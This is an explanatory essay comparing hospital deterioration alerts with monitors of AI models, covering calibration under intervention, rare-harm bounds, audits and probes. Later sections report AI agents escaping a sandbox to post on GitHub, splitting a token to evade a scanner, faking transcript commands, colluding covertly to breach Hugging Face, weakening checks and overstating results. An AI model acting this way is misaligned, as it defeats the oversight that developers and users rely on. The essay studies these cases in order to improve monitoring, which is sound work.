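*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The researchers assigned 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward either to beds with a display of the patient's changing risk or to ordinary beds. Staff didn't have to respond to the display in any particular way, and the main outcome was the same in both groups. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and the researchers had to drop these patients from the analysis from the time they moved. Clinicians tended to move sicker patients into the beds with displays, which made the groups less comparable.

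Neither CONCERN's icon nor the other display required a response, so the lack of a required response can't explain why their results differed. The two systems used different inputs (nursing records and heart monitors) and were tested on different kinds of ward, and the trials can't show which difference mattered.

Several newer results come from weaker designs. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) studied more than 23,000 high-risk patients at its 11 hospitals in New Jersey, where a high Epic Deterioration Index now alerts the rapid-response team directly. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the share of these patients' stays that included a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Such calls were the treatment in New Jersey, whereas Stanford counted them as a bad outcome that the alert was supposed to prevent.

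Comparisons of patients before and after a rollout also include the effects of every other improvement made at the same time. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023) mention one such study in which deaths also fell among patients who had never set off an alert.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* divided 2,906 patients with an alert into those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and those whom they did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients who got a response and 2.07% of the others. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff responded, would be counted as having had no response. This makes responding look protective even if it has no effect.

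*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned stepped-wedge trial that may give a more reliable answer about cardiac arrest alerts. Sites will switch from ordinary care to the alerts one after another, as they did at Kaiser Permanente, but in random order.

### How responding changes the data

The more effectively staff respond to a high score, the less dangerous that score looks in the records. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 100 have high scores. If staff did not respond to the scores, 40% of those 100 patients and 1% of the other 900 would die.

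| Response to high scores | Deaths among 100 high scores | Deaths among 900 low scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 (40%) | 9 (1%) | 0.88 |
| Prevents half of the deaths | 20 (20%) | 9 (1%) | 0.80 |
| Prevents every death | 0 (0%) | 9 (1%) | 0.45 |

In the last row, the score is as good as ever at finding patients who need help, and the ward has saved 40 lives. But an analyst who had only the scores and deaths would conclude that the score was worse than guessing. If the analyst then recalibrated it, high-scoring patients would get a risk of 0%, the ward would stop responding to them, and 40 patients would die.

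The analyst has confused two probabilities. The risk under current care is the chance of harm when staff respond to the score as they do now. The risk without a response is the same patient's chance of harm if no alert were sent and the rest of their care went on as usual. Records from a ward with working alerts provide the risk under current care, which helps the hospital plan how many beds it will need. But to decide whether to respond, staff need to know the risk without a response and how much a response would lower it.

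At Kaiser Permanente, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold when the alerts were in use. Dividing by the adjusted relative risk of 0.84 suggests that about 18.8% would have died without the alerts. A hospital that recalibrated on the lower figure would underestimate how much its patients needed the response.

At Stanford, the chance of an escalation in care fell by about 10 percentage points at the alert threshold of 65. Isotonic regression would smooth out this drop by pooling patients on either side of the threshold. The pooled estimate would be too low for patients just below it. For patients just above it, the estimate would match neither their risk with the alert nor their risk without it.

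Hospitals can estimate the risk patients would face if no one responded to an alert. They can use records from before the alerts began, as Escobar and colleagues did, but those records go out of date as patients and treatments change. They can run a new score for a while before showing it to staff. They could also withhold a random share of alerts indefinitely, but this becomes hard to justify once good evidence shows that the alerts save lives.

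### Sepsis scores before and after treatment

Doctors also act without an alert, and their actions can affect the score. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore excluded scores calculated after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

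The table gives their results for three cut-off times at the hospital's alert threshold. The net benefit calculation assumes that the benefit of warning staff about a patient with sepsis is 19 times the harm of a needless alert, so *p*ₜ is 5%.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 28 |
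| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 7 |
| Until the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | about 0 |

The 28 in the top row is misleading because it includes warnings about patients whom doctors were already treating. If we used only the scores from before doctors acted, the alerts would be worth roughly nothing at this exchange rate.

The AUROC for scores before clinical recognition varies between reports because they use different signs of recognition. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives 53%, using scores up to the blood culture order alone. The 0.47 uses scores up to whichever of the four orders came first.

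Removing the later scores also left the model with less information, so not all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is evidence that it was copying doctors. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, patient characteristics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the Epic model's fall might therefore have happened even without orders among its inputs.

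The way they scored each stay may also have helped push the AUROC below 0.5. They used the highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while many patients without sepsis had days to reach a high score.

A score that depends on clinicians' suspicions can still be useful if it passes them on to colleagues. CONCERN is built entirely on signs that a nurse is worried, and its icon shows that worry to the doctors and other nurses on the team. Epic's model, by contrast, mostly alerted doctors to what they already suspected.

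### AI monitors that block or pause

An AI monitor that blocks requests produces the same data as the imaginary ward. If it blocks every request with a score above 0.9, the logs contain no harmful answers to those requests. A developer who used these logs to estimate the probability of harmful output at each score would get zero for scores above 0.9.

Blocking a request hides only some outcomes. A reviewer can still read the request and judge whether the person intended harm, but can't read the answer the model would have written or count the people a fraud would have harmed.

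Pausing an agent leaves slightly more evidence, because users let some paused sessions continue. But users continue the sessions they think are safe, so the share that turns out harmful will usually be lower than if every paused session had continued.

Developers could borrow Stanford's method and compare sessions just above the threshold with those just below it. They have a sharp threshold and far more cases than a hospital. But the method assumes that nobody can control which side of the threshold a case falls on. That is reasonable for a patient's score, which depends on 31 clinical measurements, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. The sessions just below the threshold would then include unusually many determined attackers.

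### Replaying a session

A hospital can't treat the same patient twice, once with an alert and once without. A developer can approximate this comparison by restoring an AI agent's files, tools and conversation in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment, and rerunning the session.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a replay of this kind. It reports on the company's internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model got around its sandbox restrictions and posted them on the public site GitHub. In another session, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner could not detect it.

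OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and has since seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

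This replay tested whether the safeguards work on known kinds of failure, which is a reasonable check before restoring access, but it doesn't provide a probability of harm for a given score. OpenAI chose environments where the model had already misbehaved, so the results can't show how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI gives no counts either, but says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

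A developer could estimate the risk without a response by replaying sessions with the monitor recording scores but unable to intervene. Suppose the monitor paused an agent at a score of 0.8. The developer restores the session at that moment and runs it 200 times without the pause, and the agent deletes the customer's files in 30 of the runs. The risk without a response is about 15%, give or take 5 points. In another 200 runs with the pause in place, the agent deletes the files 4 times. The pause reduces the risk from about 15% to 2%, which gives the developer estimates of both *p* and *e* for the threshold formula from a single session. Repeating this for sessions across the range of scores, including some that the monitor didn't flag, would give a calibration curve that the monitor's interventions haven't distorted.

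Repetition matters because a single run can mislead. In one of the misses that OpenAI considered minor, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it took effect, but it might have worked in another run. OpenAI notes that the model won't always attempt the same misbehaviour in a replay, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.

The reconstruction can fail in ways that more runs don't fix. Websites change, login details expire, and a sandbox can't easily simulate a customer who would have noticed the problem and stepped in. A replay could show that a model would post its results again, but not what other people would do with them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had posted on GitHub, but other researchers had already seen them and used the method in their own work.

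Replaying dangerous sessions without intervening also requires a sandbox that the agent can't escape. The model that posted to GitHub took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox.

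## Estimating harm that is rarely or never observed

Hospitals can fit and check their scores on thousands of patients who died or deteriorated. AI developers have far fewer records of serious harm, and may have none for the harms that worry them most. They can still put an upper limit on how common such a harm is. With stronger assumptions, they can also estimate some risks that are too small to show up in ordinary testing.

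### No severe alerts in tens of millions of runs

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from the monitor that reviews its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did in one run) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI was deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

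A clean record does not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose a harm has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If no harm occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit for small medical trials. After ten patients without a bad reaction, it is 26%, compared with 30% by the rule of three, and the gap shrinks as the number of patients grows. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.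 If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the limit for OpenAI's highest severity level is about 1 in 10 million trajectories.

The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that nobody saw in trials but that doctors report once the drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. For example, after 3,000 patients without a case, the limit is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million. But if the true rate were at OpenAI's limit, we would expect about three severe cases in the next 30 million trajectories.

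The rule also depends on the monitor catching every case, the model staying the same and the trials being independent, all of which are doubtful here.

### What the monitor could have missed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm when a trial reports none. If a monitor catches only a share *t* of severe cases, the upper limit on their true rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nt*). With *t* at 10%, OpenAI's limit would be 1 in a million. If *t* could be zero, the data can't set an upper limit.

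OpenAI has some evidence about *t*. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found other incidents. By the rule of three, if employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had caught all of them, it could still be missing up to 10% of incidents of that kind. But employees report only what they notice, and a model that schemes competently would try not to be noticed. User reports are also an imperfect guide on online platforms, where *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found only a weak correlation between how common a type of banned content was and how often users reported it.

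Deliberate tests are better evidence, because the testers know what the monitor should find. To calculate *t* from them, we would need to know both how many tests raised an alert and how many did not.

An agent may also falsify the record that a monitor reads. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' transcripts. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents made a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such a substitution, always on a small scale. The agents did this to fool the program that scored their work, but the same trick could mislead a safety monitor. People can also fail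 to respond to warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The zero also depends on what counts as severe. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from the researchers' own agents. The judge found severe cases of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of an agent overstating what it had achieved in 1.8%. The 1.9% is several hundred times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The two projects covered different agents and users, but much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The SWE-chat judge counted a case as severe if it was blatant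 or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, and neither criterion requires coherent scheming.

A monitor may also overlook a kind of failure its designers never thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing for such failures. Testers record each new type of failure as it appears and keep updating an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a type they haven't seen. They stop when the limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The method controls the risk of stopping too early, at least in the simplest case, where the test inputs are independent draws from one source. It can't help if testers don't recognise a new type of failure when they see one.

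### New models and agents that act together

Companies often replace their models, and data from an old model do not put a limit on the failure rate of a new one. Suppose OpenAI had switched models after four of the five months, with steady use throughout. Only 6 million of the 30 million trajectories would come from the current model, so its limit would be 1 in 2 million. *n* would be zero for a model released the next day. The clean record published in March therefore gave no assurance about the long-running model that got around its sandbox and led OpenAI to pause access in July.

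The Hugging Face break-in shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software with known flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks and, while looking for ways to cheat, noticed that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that a single agent sent about 10% of all task assignments on the message board while it was active.

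Those 700 agents did not provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about how often an agent attacks a website. The trajectories in a clean record are not all independent either. Suppose trajectories come in groups of 700, and in each group either every agent misbehaves or none does. Thirty million clean trajectories then amount to about 43,000 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 14,000.

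The coding agents in OpenAI's March figures were doing ordinary internal work rather than a hacking test, and there is no sign that they shared a message board. Groups in which either every agent misbehaves or none does are also an extreme case, since most of the agents launched on ExploitGym did not join the attack. But agents can fail together without communicating, for example because they share a flawed instruction or a software bug.

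Developers' published test results often don't count independent trials either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, and the model could try each one 30 times. In a report on Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. Readers can't apply the rule of three without knowing what *n* counts, and a reported "0%" may be a small number rounded down.

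### Auditing the sessions that nobody flagged

A developer can learn more by having people read a random sample of sessions, including some that the monitor considered harmless. Suppose a monitor has scored 1,000,000 independent sessions, and reviewers sample from the 10,000 highest-scoring ones and from the rest:

| | 10,000 highest-scoring sessions | Other 990,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
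| Harmful among those reviewed | 20 | 0 |
| Estimated harmful in the whole group | 100 | 0 |
| Plausible range (95% confidence) | 61–154 | 0–594 |

The 594 comes from the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, for the rate of harm in the 990,000 unflagged sessions. That rate is low, but it applies to so many sessions that most of the uncertainty about the total comes from this group, in which reviewers found no harm. The monitor's true-positive rate is just as uncertain. If the top group contains 100 harmful sessions, the monitor has caught between 14% and 100% of the total.

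Reviewers who read the other 8,000 high-scoring sessions would learn exactly how many in that group were harmful. But if they instead read 8,000 more unflagged sessions and found no harm, the limit of 594 would fall to 228. To bring it down to 100, they would have to read 29,700 unflagged sessions in all and find no harm in any of them.

Each harmful session in the top sample stands for five, because reviewers read one in five. A single harmful session in the other sample would stand for 198 and raise the estimated total from 100 to 298. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that estimates become unstable when a few cases carry such large weights. It recommends dividing cases into groups by score and sampling the more suspicious cases in each group more heavily. This usually finds more harmful cases for the same effort. However,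 if reviewers still find none, the upper limit on harm depends on the part of the traffic they sampled most thinly, so they also need to sample enough of the lowest-scoring sessions.

The audit also gives a rough map from score to probability. A session in the top group has about a 1% chance of being harmful, and a session outside it has at most a 0.06% chance on average. Pinterest uses a finer map to measure how much of what its users see belongs to certain categories, as described in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). A language model labels a fresh sample of content every day, and Pinterest uses the labels to calculate what share of the content in each band of scores belongs to a category. To estimate the category's share of what any group of users sees, Pinterest multiplies each band's share by how often that band appears in what the group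 sees, then adds up the results.

In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Changes were harder to measure. When Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content, one category fell by 19% according to direct labelling but by 27% according to the score bands. The method estimates a rate in a population, and the two categories in that test made up roughly 1% and 4% of views. A severe AI failure may be thousands of times rarer, in which case almost every band would contain no labelled cases of it.

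### The risk of a harmful answer to one request

An audit finds only harm that has already happened. A developer with access to the model can also estimate how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. Language models' output is usually partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when the request is repeated.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to get past their safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The corresponding figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

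Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing power, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, and collected answers from this unsafe version. They then gave less weight to answers that the original model was less likely to write:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ (*p*/*q*) × *h*

Here *k* is the number of answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to an answer, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, and the estimated risk is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

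The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the direct estimates used 10,000 answers per request, too few to check risks far below 1 in 10,000. The support for the paper's estimates below 1 in a million is mainly theoretical. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which tests a newer method against this one, also uses 10,000 direct samples for its experiment on harmful requests, but more than a million for its other experiment, on toxic stories. Angell and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The method requires access to the model's weights, an automated judge decides what is harmful, and the tests covered single answers rather than long conversations or agents' actions.

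The result is the risk of one request, and it may be a poor guide to the risk of similar requests. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest rewording, the chance was 28%.

### Forecasting from tested requests to new ones

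A developer therefore needs to know how risk varies across the requests that people will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had already developed a way to forecast this. They measure the risk of each request in a test set, then use the riskiest ones to predict how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set.

The forecast assumes that the worst risk grows in a regular way. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst risk shrinks by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

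| Number of requests | Logarithm (base 10) of the worst risk | Worst risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest risks in each test set. To test it, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A developer could use forecasts this rough to decide which dangers to investigate first, but not to promise that a risk is below 1 in 10,000.

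The worst risk is still the risk of a single request. Jones and colleagues also forecast a population measure, the chance that at least one of many requests gets a harmful answer. This chance can be high even when each request's risk is low, because small risks add up over many requests, as they do over the tokens of a long response in TRACE.

To save computing power, in most tests they measured only the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence or keyword. Angell and colleagues' method covers any answer that a judge considers harmful, so it can supply better inputs for such forecasts. Angell's team used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risks of the rest, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the remaining requests were new versions of questions already included in the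 30%.

Both papers assume that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model and that customers may start using it for new purposes. Their forecasts also cover at most 1,000 times as many requests as they tested, while widely used models answer billions of requests a day.

### Tracking an average with few true labels

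A developer may be less interested in the worst request than in whether harm is becoming more common. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few trustworthy labels with many labels from an automated judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − judge's rate on checked cases)

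Suppose a judge labels 3% of 100,000 sessions harmful. People check another 1,000 sessions and label 20 harmful, while the judge labels 30 of the same sessions harmful. The judge's rate is one percentage point too high on the checked sessions, so the estimate for the whole population is 3% minus 1%, or 2%. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the judge is poor. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, because when its labels mostly agree with people's, the difference between them varies less than the labels themselves.

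The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average risk since deployment has risen by more than a tolerated amount. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered test questions, with one true label and 15 automated ones at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for true labels alone. With a stronger model, GPT-4.1, as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues accepted up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

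This gain is useful but modest, and it concerns wrong answers, which are common. The method helps much less when people find no harm. Suppose an automated judge had classified every unflagged session in the audit above as harmless. The 5,000 human reviews would match its results, so the correction would be zero. But those reviews couldn't rule out that the judge had missed harm in up to 0.06% of sessions, so the limit would still be 594.

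### Probes trained on a handful of harmful cases

A developer who has found a few harmful cases can use them to train a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim used one to ten positive examples to train probes for two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers from a language model. They compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all the negative examples they had, which was 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

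For the five best types of probe, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share caught rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 points for dishonest answers. Results were mixed on spam text messages, a kind of spam the probes had not been trained on. The AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3.1 points.

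A developer could also generate artificial examples. When Tyagi and Heimersheim doubled the number of positive examples with spam written by a language model, the probes improved about as much as they would have with twice as many real examples. With ten or twenty times as many, performance got worse, perhaps because the probes were learning that model's writing style. The monitored model is another source of examples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) benchmarks methods that search for the transcripts a model would be most likely to produce when it shows a given rare behaviour.

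Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model, so their results may not extend to subtle misbehaviour. Their probes also score single cases without giving a probability of harm. They tested the probes on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so the results provide no base rate.

They also had many more positive examples for testing than for training, which a developer facing a rare harm would not have. With ten known cases, a developer might train a probe on five and test it on the other five. Even if the probe detected all five, its true-positive rate could be as low as 55%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. This lower bound applies only to harmful cases like those already found.
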